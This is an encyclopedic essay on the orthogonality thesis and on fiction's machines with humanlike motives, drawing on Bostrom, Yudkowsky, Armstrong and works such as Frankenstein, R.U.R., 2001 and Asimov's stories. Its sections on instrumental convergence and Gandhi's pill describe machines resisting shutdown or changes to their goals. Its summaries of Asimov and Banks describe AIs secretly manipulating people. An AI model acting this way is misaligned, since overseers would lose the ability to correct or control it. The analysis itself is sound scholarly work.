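# The orthogonality thesis and fiction's intelligent machines with humanlike motives

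## What the orthogonality thesis says

The orthogonality thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

Many well-known stories about thinking machines assume that feelings come with intelligence. As a computer grows more capable, it begins to hate the people who built it, or to love one of them. Bostrom instead asks the reader to picture a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Greater intelligence would make this machine better at counting. It might invent new instruments, and it might come to understand human love and hatred in great detail if that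 helped with the counting. But it need not come to love or hate anyone, or lose interest in counting sand.

The paperclip machine is a better-known and older example. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists every attempt to change that goal. If well-meaning programmers gave it the goal by mistake, it would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The same passage describes a gentler machine, whose top goal is to serve humanity or one particular human, and which has no desire to revolt or "liberate" itself. Neither machine has the wish for freedom that a person in its place would probably have.

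Storytellers who give intelligent machines human motives are anthropomorphizing them, which means attributing human traits to something without grounds for expecting them. People do the same when they say a car "doesn't want" to start. Bostrom thinks an artificial mind could be far less human in its motives than an alien. The alien would be a product of evolution, so it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, injury or its young, and a social alien might resent free-riders. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake.

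### Intelligence, final goals and instrumental goals

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents a possible agent. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, so moving along one axis doesn't require moving along the other. The graph is only a loose picture because goals have no natural order from low to high. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal.

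Intelligence here means skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. A driver who knows every shortcut in a city has some of this skill, and she has the same amount whether she is driving an ambulance or a getaway car.

Bostrom deliberately leaves good judgement about ends out of his definition of intelligence. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. When he plans ahead, he prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest ache on any other day. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because his argument requires only that the man could still plan superbly. Readers who use "intelligence" to mean something closer to wisdom will find the thesis false almost by definition, but their disagreement with Bostrom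 is about the word, and the sand-counting machine would behave the same under either usage.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach something else. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an everyday example in *Orthogonality*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which expands on their 2025 book. One person learns carpentry because she needs a table, while her neighbour learns it because he enjoys the work. Carpentry is an instrumental goal for her and a final goal for him, but someone who only saw them sawing might not be able to tell which was which.

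The same difficulty arises with machines. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, which defends a narrower version of the thesis, offers an informal rule: an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A machine that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances presumably has ice cream among its goals. But the rule alone cannot separate final goals from instrumental ones, since a machine that always ends up with money may be acquiring it only to spend.

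### Exceptions

The definition includes the words "more or less" because the thesis has exceptions, of which Bostrom names three. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because they take up a lot of memory. An agent may also have to build its goals into the way it makes decisions before they count as its goals, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

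Bostrom calls these constraints weak. The writer Lincoln Cannon objected in the same month that at least two of them seem strong (*How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, 2012). But the demands on memory and processing, as Bostrom describes them, set a minimum intelligence for each goal and no maximum, so a mind may not be intelligent enough for an elaborate goal. Fiction's portrayal of machines would be right only if some minds were too intelligent to have a simple goal, and neither demand rules out a simple goal for an intelligent mind.

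Armstrong concedes more than Bostrom, writing that the thesis "taken literally" "is false". Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent might want to be much less efficient, for example, or to impress people who want it to be less efficient. It is hard to see how an agent with such a goal could have become intelligent. Other goals are too unwieldy for any mind to use. If a goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or if the agent needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is, the agent cannot function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale.

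Armstrong therefore restricts the thesis to final goals that are of feasible complexity and do not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. High-intelligence agents can exist with more or less any such goal. Counting sand and making paperclips both easily meet these conditions. Even an impossible goal can meet them, because an agent can pursue something it will never achieve. For example, a machine could try to refute a basic rule of classical logic, and a clever one would quickly see that this amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent.

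### Weak and strong forms

*Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference entry edited by Yudkowsky and others, distinguishes two forms of the claim. In the weak form, an intelligent agent with a given odd goal is possible. For example, a mind can work out how to make paperclips, so some possible agent makes them because it wants paperclips. In the strong form, such an agent need not be more complicated, inefficient or defective than any other.

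Yudkowsky explains the strong form by imagining that powerful aliens offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip it makes. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a great many. They would also keep growing food, because they would need it to go on making paperclips. According to the strong form, a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the job at least as well as people who wanted the payment.

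The comparison also shows what would refute the strong form. Suppose a paperclip machine could keep its goal only if some defect stopped it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and that this defect also made it worse at planning. The hired paperclip makers would not need the defect and could outperform the machine. The strong form would then be false, but the weak form would still be true, because the machine would still be possible.

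Some goals are hard for everyone. For example, nobody could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, even if they were paid to, so a machine's failure to achieve that goal isn't evidence against either form of the thesis.

Both forms of the thesis concern the whole space of possible designs, so they allow for a particular design that suits only some goals. AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent, can only pursue goals that are direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would not be easy to give it the goal of having large diamonds in the outside world. This is not an objection to the thesis as long as some other design can have that goal.

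The thesis contradicts what Yudkowsky calls inevitabilist views, including two that could each be the plot of a film. One is that any AI will end up pursuing only its own survival, whatever its makers intended. The other is that an AI built to make paperclips would reflect on its goal, reject it as stupid and come to value all sapient life.

### What the thesis does not claim

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which are likely. Its name can mislead, because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", and a reader might conclude that the builders of an intelligent machine would choose its goal at random. Bostrom does not believe that all goals are equally likely, and he expects a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, to be easier to create than one with humanlike values. Armstrong points out that a specific team with specific methods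 and aims will build the first AIs, and that it will probably concentrate on a narrow range of goals.

The thesis also does not imply that anyone can install a goal at will. Bostrom warns in a footnote that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal might be difficult in practice, even for people who knew how to build one. *If Anyone Builds It* has the same caveat, that any given method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil and others harder. For designers, Armstrong reduces the thesis mainly to a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so they must work to put them in. The thesis is equally compatible with their success, since a kind machine is one of the possible ones.

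The thesis is also separate from moral relativism. Yudkowsky insists that it describes which agents can exist, not what they ought to do. Someone who believes that kindness is objectively better than paperclips can still accept it. According to If Anyone Builds It, a machine with an alien goal could "ace a written exam on ethics" without being motivated by its correct answers.

The thesis conflicts with one moral theory, the view that any mind that understands what is right must be motivated to do it. Yudkowsky treats the two as incompatible. Bostrom thinks they can be reconciled, because a machine might plan perfectly yet lack whatever faculty is needed to fully understand moral facts.

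### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom pairs the orthogonality thesis with a second one, instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, because those means help with almost anything. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats the standard illustration that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A coffee-fetching machine has a reason to stay in working order even if it places no value on its own existence. Other candidates for shared instrumental goals include gaining resources, information and greater intelligence, and protecting one's present goals from tampering. Bostrom compares such goals to filing a tax return. People with quite different aims all file because the trouble from not filing would interfere with those aims, and nobody would normally call this a human "drive" to file taxes.

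Scholars disagree about how much this lets anyone predict. Tarsney finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but he argues that ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing something about its final goals.

Because of instrumental convergence, a machine without humanlike motives can still act like the machines in fiction. A sand-counting machine that fights off the engineer who has come to unplug it would look much like a machine that hates her, but its motive would be to keep counting sand.

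### A test for precursors

Whether the thesis is true and whether it was new are separate questions. Its truth is still disputed. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), for instance, rejects the separation of intelligence from values on the grounds that what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Whether the thesis was new is a historical question, and answering it requires a standard for what counts as an earlier version, because anyone who already knows the thesis can find a hint of it in almost any old tale about a servant who obeys too literally.

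The precursor test is this reference's own standard; neither Bostrom nor his critics proposed it. It has four conditions:

1. The mind in the work is highly intelligent.
2. Its final goal is foreign to human motives.
3. Greater intelligence leaves that goal as it was.
4. The author makes the point about minds in general.

A work that meets conditions 1 to 3 illustrates the thesis. Only a work that also meets condition 4 states it.

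Requiring high intelligence excludes machines that do harm because they are too stupid to understand an order. Requiring a foreign goal excludes the vengeful computer and the one that wants power for its own sake, since people know that wish well. A machine that wanted power only to count sand would meet this requirement. Condition 3 excludes stories in which a clever machine starts with a very strange goal but outgrows it as it learns, which would support the opposite view. As for generality, a novelist can invent one strange mind without having any opinion about what other minds could be like.

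Bostrom's 2003 paper meets all four conditions. Its paperclip machine is superintelligent and has a goal that no human being has for its own sake. Bostrom argues that an agent with a clearly defined top goal, however capable, would not rationally exchange that goal for another. He concludes more generally that artificial intellects "need not have humanlike motives". By this standard, he had stated the thesis nine years before he published it under its present name.

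## Resentful, loving and wise machines in fiction

A resentful machine in a story doesn't contradict the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis allows for machines with human motives as well as strange ones. The story conflicts with the thesis only if the machine becomes resentful simply by becoming more intelligent. Authors often add another cause, such as an injury or a set of artificial glands. One way to check is to imagine the same character, equally intelligent, without that cause. If the hatred or love disappears, intelligence did not cause it.

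Between them, eight well-known works or series depict resentful, loving and wise machines. In most, the machine's motive has a cause other than its intelligence, although several are easy to remember as stories about machines that just became too clever.

### Resentment

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein assembles a body and brings it to life. The creature isn't a machine, but writers have reused his story for robots ever since, and Isaac Asimov called the fear that robots will turn on their makers the "Frankenstein complex". The creature is intelligent. Hiding in a hovel beside a cottage, he learns French by watching the family through a chink in the wall, and he goes on to read Milton and Plutarch. He also becomes a murderer, and someone who remembered only his intelligence and his murders might suppose that his intelligence led him to kill.

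The creature himself gives a different account, saying that "misery made me a fiend." He loves the family next door and secretly does them small kindnesses. When he introduces himself to the blind father, the old man receives him well, but the son comes home and beats the creature with a stick. The creature could tear the young man limb from limb, but he holds back. He burns the cottage only after the family has abandoned it. Even after that, he rescues a girl from drowning, and the man with her shoots him for it. He then vows hatred of all mankind, but he later promises Victor that his "evil passions" will go if Victor makes him a companion.

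The creature is pleading his own case. Victor suspects a trick and never delivers the companion, so the novel never shows whether the creature would keep his promise. But Victor's own explanation is that he is dealing with a devil, and he doesn't suggest that learning corrupted the creature.

Intelligence makes the suffering of Frankenstein's creature worse. He complains that "sorrow only increased with knowledge", because books and conversation taught him about families and property, and he had neither. This knowledge hurt him only because he already wanted company, and a creature without that wish could have learned the same facts without being hurt.

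Shelley's creature also reflects on where his values came from. He attributes his admiration for peaceful lawgivers to the gentle family that gave him his first impression of humanity. If he had first met a young soldier "burning for glory and slaughter", he might have admired other things. So the same mind could have ended up with different values, which is part of what the orthogonality thesis claims, although both sets of values here are human.

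Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923) gave English the word "robot". Its robots are made of artificial flesh, which a factory mixes in vats, and at the start they have intelligence and almost nothing else. Domin, the factory's general manager, tells a visitor named Helena Glory that they have "an enormously developed intelligence, but they have no soul". Dennis Jerz's summary of the play quotes Domin's joke that they would "make fine university professors", since they remember everything and think of nothing new. Domin's typist Sulla, a robot who knows four languages, agrees that she would let the staff cut her open. When Helena suggests paying the robots wages, the head of their training replies that there is nothing they would want to buy.

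Ten years later the robots exterminate humanity. While they surround the house, Dr Gall, the head of the factory's physiological department, confesses that he has been secretly altering some of them for three years. He changed a few details of their bodies, chiefly their "irritability". Helena, now Domin's wife, had asked him to give the robots souls because she hoped that they couldn't hate people if they were a little more human. Gall believes that this change led to the revolt, so the play doesn't present the revolt as simply the result of robots growing clever.

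However, the business manager, Busman, disagrees with Gall. He works out that Gall altered only a few hundred robots, about one for every million of the old kind, and blames the number of robots. Governments had also armed them and used them as soldiers. Robots had shown signs of trouble at least seven years before Gall began. In the first act, they already suffer from "Robot's Cramp", in which a robot suddenly throws down whatever it is holding and gnashes its teeth. The managers think this is a mechanical fault and send the robot to be destroyed, while Helena thinks it is the soul.

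The best evidence for a link with intelligence is Radius, the leader of the revolt. According to Helena, Gall gave Radius a better brain than any other robot's or a human's. She put him in charge of the library so that he could read everything. Radius concludes that he needs no master because he knows everything, and then that he wants to be master over people. But Gall also made him more sensitive. When Gall pricks his hand and threatens him with a painful death, Radius trembles and his heart flutters like a human heart, whereas Sulla had been indifferent to the same prospect. The play therefore doesn't show whether intelligence or sensitivity made him rebel. Radius later offers a third explanation. He says that robots who want to be human must slaughter and dominate, as anyone can learn from reading history.

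Hal, the ship's computer in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills four of the five astronauts on board. Clarke traces the killings to an order from the mission's planners to hide the real purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole, the two astronauts who were awake. In a passage reprinted in the LitCharts study guide to *2001*, Clarke writes that Hal "had been created innocent" and was now "living a lie". The strain of concealing the truth leads him to make errors. According to a LitCharts chapter summary, Hal might still have coped if he had not also faced disconnection, which to him meant death.

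Hal's orders change, but his intelligence doesn't. If he had nothing to hide, he would presumably have reached Saturn with his crew alive. He also probably doesn't resent anyone. Clarke writes that Hal would remove the source of his frustrations "without rancor" and then continue the mission alone. This makes him similar to the sand-counting machine that fights off its engineer.

Clarke also makes Hal humanlike by comparing him to "a neurotic who could not observe his own symptoms", a line that accompanies the philosopher Daniel Dennett's essay *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020). Bowman stops feeling betrayed when he realizes that what happened to Hal could have happened to a man. So Hal has something like a guilty conscience, but has it from the beginning. Stanley Kubrick's film, released the same year as the novel, explains much less of this, which is probably why many people think of Hal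 as a computer that just turned on its crew.

### Love

In the last act of *R.U.R.*, after the humans are gone, two robots fall in love, and their story goes against the idea that love comes with intelligence. Gall had made one of them in the image of Helena and considered her a failure, "lovely, but stupid" and no good for work. In their first scene together, the other robot, Primus, is trying to read a scientist's book about the secret of life, and she tells him to leave it and come look at the sunrise.

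In Lester del Rey's short story "Helen O'Loy" (1938), a robot repairman and his friend, a doctor who specializes in glands, buy a household robot and fit her with a mechanical equivalent of human emotions. She spends her first days at home watching romantic serials and falls in love with the repairman. They marry, and when he dies of old age she chooses to be destroyed with him. Her love comes from the emotions the two men added and the serials she watched, so an equally intelligent robot without those emotions would have done the housework without falling in love.

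Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) follows a household robot, Andrew Martin, for two hundred years. He becomes attached to his owner's younger daughter, discovers a talent for carving wood, buys his freedom, and gradually replaces his metal body with an organic one. He wants to be human, and because people won't accept an immortal as one of them, he finally arranges for his brain to fail so that he will die.

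Asimov traces Andrew's human desires to a difference that was there when he left the factory, though the story can look like a case of intelligence producing them because his ambitions grow as he studies throughout his life. Soon after Andrew begins to carve, an expert at the manufacturer explains that the mathematics of robot brains allows only approximate solutions, and that a robot occasionally comes out differently. The company is displeased and designs later robots more tightly to prevent any more like him. Andrew's learning builds on this initial difference, and his family encourages him and helps him in court. No other robot in the story develops his wish to be human.

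Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) comes closer to linking motive to intelligence. Theodore, a lonely man, buys an operating system that names itself Samantha. She is funny and affectionate within minutes, before she has had time to grow. She tells him that her character draws on the personalities of the programmers who wrote her, so her warmth, like Helen's, comes from her makers.

In Spike Jonze's *Her*, the operating system Samantha learns at enormous speed and begins to find conversation with other operating systems more absorbing than conversation with Theodore. She admits that she is talking to 8,316 others while she talks to him, and that she is in love with 641 of them. Finally, all the operating systems leave for a place where people can't follow. Jonze uses Samantha's growing intelligence to explain why she outgrows the life Theodore wants with her, but not why she loves. The orthogonality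 thesis allows for a mind that changes in this way, and the film contradicts it only if the film implies that any mind that grew as much would end up wanting to leave.

### Wisdom

Asimov's robots obey three Laws, which their manufacturer builds into every brain. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four giant computers called the Machines manage the world's economy on the same principle. When small inefficiencies appear in the economy, the head of the world government asks Susan Calvin, an expert on robot minds, whether the Machines are making mistakes.

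She concludes that they aren't. The people who lose their jobs or contracts through these errors belong to a movement that wants to abolish the Machines. The Machines have worked out that humanity would suffer without them, so they are quietly removing the threat while harming each person as little as they can. The politician calls this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, because the Machines know better than anyone what is good for humanity.

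Asimov's Machines need great intelligence to run the world so discreetly, but they care about people because engineers built the First Law into them. Without that law, the same skill would give them no reason to protect anyone. The Machines have widened the Law from individual people to humanity as a whole, and this is the one step that might suggest wisdom grows out of intelligence. Asimov leaves open whether they replaced their original goal or only understood it better, but either way they started from a concern for human welfare that engineers gave them.

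The Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels (1987–2012) are further beyond human intelligence than any of Asimov's machines. They run the starships and artificial worlds of a rich interstellar society, the Culture, and most of them are kind and funny and look after billions of people who could not control them. A reader could easily conclude that a sufficiently intelligent mind will be benevolent.

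Banks complicates this in two of the books. In *Excession* (1996), a group of Minds secretly manipulates a cruel alien species into a war, and other Minds are appalled when they find out, so Minds of similar ability disagree about what is worth doing. In *Look to Windward* (2000), some civilizations have tried to build AIs with no trace of their makers' culture. These "perfect" AIs always leave the physical universe straight away, a step Banks calls Subliming. The Culture's Minds stay and look after people because their makers gave them some of the Culture's own character.

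The perfect AIs are still a problem for the thesis. If every mind without an inherited culture makes the same choice, then intelligence in Banks's universe does lead towards one particular goal, though that goal isn't kindness.

### Stories in which intelligence is the cause

Some works make intelligence the cause of a machine's motives. In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future explains that a military computer network "got smart", saw all people as a threat and decided to exterminate them. He gives no other reason. Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) is more explicit, and its machine is friendlier. Engineers keep adding hardware to a computer on the Moon until it has more connections than a human brain has neurons, and then it becomes conscious. It is lonely and fond of practical jokes, though nobody designed it to have either trait.

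Only the second of these, Heinlein's lonely computer, clearly conflicts with the orthogonality thesis. Instrumental convergence alone could set a network with almost any goal against people who might switch it off, but a computer has no such general reason to be lonely. Heinlein's narrator seems to assume that a mind of a certain size will have a personality much like a person's, which the thesis denies.

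*Her* and the Culture novels have a partial link of this kind, and *R.U.R.* has one if the reader gives more weight to Radius's brain than to his nerves. The other five of the eight works do not. Their characters' motives come from other sources: the creature's loneliness, Hal's contradictory orders, Helen's artificial emotions, Andrew's unusual brain and the Machines' First Law.

### Surveys of the genre

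Eight works are a small sample, and famous ones may be unusual. The largest relevant survey is Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), which examines 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and identifies four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will let them live much longer, but fear losing their identity in the process. They hope for a life without work, but fear becoming redundant. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires, but fear that people will no longer need one another. They hope for power over others, but fear that the machines will rise up against them.

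The resentful machine belongs under the last of these fears. The loving machine belongs mostly under the third pair, and Theodore, who neglects his human friends for Samantha, fits both halves of it. But Cave and Dihal classify works by what people want from machines or fear about them, so a robot revolt counts as an uprising whether the robots are angry, following a bad order or protecting a supply of paperclips. The figure of 300 works therefore doesn't show how often authors trace a machine's motives to its intelligence.

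A 2018 Royal Society report on AI narratives describes common features of the stories, such as the tendency to give AI a body and to go to utopian or dystopian extremes. The report is based on discussions at four workshops in Cambridge and London between May 2017 and May 2018, so it summarises expert opinion and is not a count of stories. The tendency to give AI a body may matter here, because audiences more readily expect human feelings from a machine with a human face. Beentjes, in a Leiden University student thesis on fiction up to 2015, writes that AI only began to appear often in literature in the 1950s. On that dating, *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* are influential but earlier than most of the genre.

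Claims about what most stories assume will rest on examples until someone surveys the fiction. To settle the matter, the survey would have to record, for each work, what the machine wants and what in the story made it want that.

### The writers' defence

Writers have a good reason to give machines humanlike motives. Readers follow a story by following what a character wants, and they care about the outcome because they can imagine wanting it too. A machine that counts sand can't be tempted or have a change of heart; it can only count or be prevented from counting. If Andrew Martin were such a machine, his mind would be more unusual, but there would be no story. Even technical details serve the plot. Asimov's Laws are "a storytelling device", as Dihal remarks in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, and many of his robot stories depend on the Laws having unexpected results.

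The defence is stronger still where the robots stand for people. Objecting that a real robot wouldn't resent its treatment is then like objecting to George Orwell's *Animal Farm* because pigs can't run a farm. In *R.U.R.*, when Helena says that a town council "engaged" some robots as street sweepers, Domin corrects her: the council bought them. Radius complains that humans "only give orders" and do nothing but talk, which is what an angry factory worker might say about the management. Čapek wrote in 1923 that he had been much more interested in people than in robots. Frankenstein's creature talks like a neglected child and reproaches Victor that no father watched over his infancy. Andrew Martin earns money with his carvings and offers it to his owner for his freedom, as some enslaved Americans did.

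This seems a complete answer for Shelley and Čapek, who were not trying to predict how artificial minds would behave. It is less obviously an answer for Clarke and Asimov, who wanted readers to find their machines technically plausible. The makers of *2001* took advice from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. Asimov disliked stories in which robots destroy their makers, partly because he thought engineers would build safeguards into a dangerous product, as they do with any other tool, which is a claim about real machines. But these two authors need the defence least, because Hal's motives come from his orders and the Machines' motives come from their Laws. Heinlein's lonely computer is more open to criticism, because his narrator offers the number of its connections as an explanation.

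The defence also covers only the writers. Readers can still draw conclusions about real machines from a story meant as a fable, and critics such as Yudkowsky charge that they do. Dihal finds it "slightly terrifying" that a 100-page US Navy report referred to Asimov's Laws. In the same article Beth Singler, who made a documentary about whether robots should feel pain, complains that fiction about AI is too dystopian. She then predicts that a superior AI would break laws as people do, because "It's what we do." She is inferring how a machine would behave from how humans behave. The article doesn't show that she got the idea from fiction, but it does show that people seriously make this inference about the future.

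The stronger the writers' defence that stories need characters whose wants a reader can share, the less their stories can support the view that human motives come with intelligence. If stories do need such characters, fiction would be full of humanlike machines whatever real machines turned out to be like, and their popularity would reflect what readers enjoy.

The argument that stories need machines with human motives may also be too strong. A story needs a character whose wants the reader can follow, but that character doesn't have to be the machine. The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" hardly speak, and the reader follows Calvin and the worried politician instead. Hal is frightening partly because he is so calm, and most of what he does would make just as much sense if he only wanted to complete his mission. Other writers had already written stories about intelligent minds with goals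 no human has. Human motives make a machine easier to write about, which is enough to explain why fictional machines so often have them.

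## The case that intelligence leaves goals open

Discounting fiction as evidence about real machines removes one reason to reject the orthogonality thesis but gives no reason to accept it. Defenders of the thesis have positive arguments, though they usually start by explaining why people so easily believe the opposite.

### Aliens who desire human women

Covers of pulp science fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky (2006) discusses these covers in a draft chapter later published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), and Bostrom quotes the passage just before he states the orthogonality thesis. An insect-like alien with its own evolutionary history would have no reason to desire human women. Yudkowsky thinks the artists probably never considered the monster's mind, rather than believing that all minds desire the same things. They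 found the woman attractive and painted her as if attractiveness were a property like height, which any creature would notice. The probability theorist E. T. Jaynes called this error the mind projection fallacy, which means mistaking a fact about one's own state of mind for a fact about the object.

An illustrator might defend the cover by supposing that the alien first preferred hard exoskeletons, then met human women, noticed how much softer their skin is, and re-engineered itself to like soft skin. Yudkowsky calls this a "fallacy-at-one-remove". This alien reasons its way to the human preference, but an alien that likes exoskeletons has no motive to make itself like anything else. People make the same mistake about AI when they accept that a machine might start out wanting paperclips but expect it to think the matter over and choose a goal that humans consider worthier.

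Yudkowsky thinks people attribute humanlike motives to machines without noticing. Humans evolved to predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, and every powerful intelligence their ancestors met was human. He cites a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil, whose subjects firmly believed that God can be in many places at once. Yet when they retold stories in which God did things like save people from drowning, they described him as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. They also pictured it in human terms, though less strongly than the first group pictured God. The experiment tested how people imagine a mind's location and attention, not its motives, so it supports Yudkowsky's point only by analogy.

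### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, makes the related complaint that people treat films and novels about AI as precedents, though few take them for prophecies. When he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing he heard was a comparison with the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. When told to suppose that someone builds a very smart AI, people ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had really happened.

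Yudkowsky objects that a storyteller can't say "I don't know". A forecaster who is unsure what weapon the hero will carry can give a titanium sword a 30% chance and a crowbar 20%, but a novelist has to pick one. A finished story therefore describes a single, very detailed possibility out of a huge number. Asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* skips the larger question of why that possibility deserves attention ahead of all the others. Yudkowsky admits that he has treated fiction as evidence himself. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel to argue that brain-computer interfaces wouldn't make people much more intelligent, he protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then remembered that the character wasn't real.

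The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, so an invented case like the paperclip machine can support it, as long as the case contains no hidden contradiction. The paperclip machine would be as poor a guide as fiction's machines to what goals real machines will probably have.

### The size of the space of minds

Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different, but their brains have the same parts and the same kinds of neuron. Someone who saw the two brains side by side might be unable to tell whose was whose. Yudkowsky puts the whole human species in one tiny circle on a map of all possible minds. Artificial intelligences fill nearly all the rest, and he suggests that two AI designs could differ more than a person differs from a petunia.

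He adds a rough calculation in his later reference entry on the thesis. Suppose a full description of a mind takes a million bits, or a string of a million ones and zeros. There are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 such strings. If even one of them describes a mind that wants only paperclips, then such a mind is possible and the claim that no mind wants only paperclips is false. It is therefore very bold to claim to know what all intelligent minds must want.

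Yudkowsky concedes that this argument is "exceptionally generic", because it applies equally to any property a mind might have. A large number of possibilities doesn't make an impossible thing possible. For example, there are infinitely many whole numbers, but none is a prime divisible by ten. If high intelligence and a paperclip goal were incompatible in that way, no mind could have both, however many possible minds there were. The argument works better against the assumption that AI is a single kind of creature with a fixed character for us to discover.

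### Paperclips for money

Yudkowsky gives a stronger argument that an intelligent machine could want paperclips when he compares it to people whom aliens pay to make them. To earn the money, people would need to work out how many paperclips a given plan would produce and how to find a plan that produces a great many. These are questions of fact, and the answers don't depend on why anyone is asking. If people can answer them for money, Yudkowsky reasons, a machine could answer them because it wants the paperclips.

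Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent machine that cared only about paperclips would still do science, because science leads to more paperclips. A critic might object that people would have an advantage because they are curious. They would study electromagnetism for its own sake and stumble on better ways of making wire, while the machine would ignore physics. Yudkowsky answers that the critic has described a better plan for making paperclips, and an intelligent machine could see this as well as the critic can.

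This answer is convincing for a machine that already plans well, but less convincing about how the machine learned to plan. The people in the example learned to reason as children, when curiosity, boredom and a wish for approval directed their attention, long before anyone offered them money. Their success would show that a mind with human motives can serve a strange goal, but not that a mind could have acquired the same skills with only that goal to guide it.

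This difficulty doesn't arise for idealized agents. Researchers can write down formulas for agents that pursue any goal, given enormous computing power. According to Yudkowsky, by early 2017 the most advanced of these designs could also examine and rewrite themselves without losing their goals, but the computing time they needed grew impractically fast as problems got larger. He argues that anyone who expects every AI to end up valuing sapient life must explain why engineers could make such designs efficient for that goal but never for making paperclips. This is a fair challenge, though nobody had yet made the designs efficient for any goal.

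### A worked example

A small calculation shows what defenders mean when they say that better prediction serves any goal. Suppose that a planner has three plans available.

| Plan | Paperclips made | People helped |
|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 80 |
| C | 300 | 30 |

A planner that can't predict anything has to pick among the three plans at random. It averages 433 paperclips, the mean of 900, 100 and 300, or about 37 people helped if its goal is to help people. A slightly better planner can recognize and avoid the worst plan for its goal but can't tell the other two apart, so it averages 600 paperclips or 55 people helped. A perfect predictor gets 900 paperclips by choosing plan A, or helps 80 people by choosing plan B.

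Better prediction therefore raises the score from 433 to 600 to 900 for one goal and from 37 to 55 to 80 for the other, but it never changes which column the planner tries to maximize. The paperclip planner correctly predicts that plan A helps nobody and that plan B helps 80 people. It still chooses plan A because the number of people helped has no effect on its choice.

The example gives this result because it separates the goal from the predictions at the start. Programmers can build a planner like that, so at least one kind of mind works as the thesis says. But a mind may instead learn its goals while it learns how the world works, and the same experience may shape both. A learner that cared only about paperclips might never pay enough attention to people to fill in the last column, while one that became good at filling it in might come to care about it in the process. The example doesn't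 show how often either would happen.

Yudkowsky recognizes a version of this problem. In 2006 he called treating capability and motive as separate things "a useful slice but an anthropomorphic one". He prefers to talk about an optimization process, a system that steers the world towards a narrow range of outcomes. For example, when a friend drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know, he can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict where the car will end up. Describing a system this way doesn't require it to have a separate part that contains the goal.

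### Gandhi's pill

Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment to argue that a machine able to rewrite its own program would have reason to keep its current goal, though people often expect it to choose a better one. Gandhi doesn't want anyone to be murdered, and someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. He knows that if he took it, he would act on that desire and people would die. He refuses because he judges this future by the values he has now, even though he might be perfectly happy with his new values after taking the pill.

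A paperclip machine would refuse to become kind for the same reason. Caring about people would lead it to make fewer paperclips, and the number of paperclips is all it considers when deciding whether to change. Greater intelligence would only make it better at predicting how many paperclips it would lose.

Bostrom lists several cases in which an agent would have reason to change its own final goals. It might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it in a deal. It might already want to become compassionate, and change its goals accordingly. It might delete a part of a goal that takes up storage but will almost never matter. In each case, the reason for the change comes from something the agent already wants, so these cases don't support the idea that intelligence alone would give an agent a new goal.

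The argument is weaker for an agent that doesn't know its own goals as well as Gandhi does. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they aren't sure exactly what those values are, and a machine that had picked up its goals haphazardly might be in the same position. A machine might also change itself by mistake. In 2006, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could check changes to its own code by formal proof, as engineers do with computer chips. He described this as one way an AI might keep its goals, but didn't claim that anyone knew how to build such an AI.

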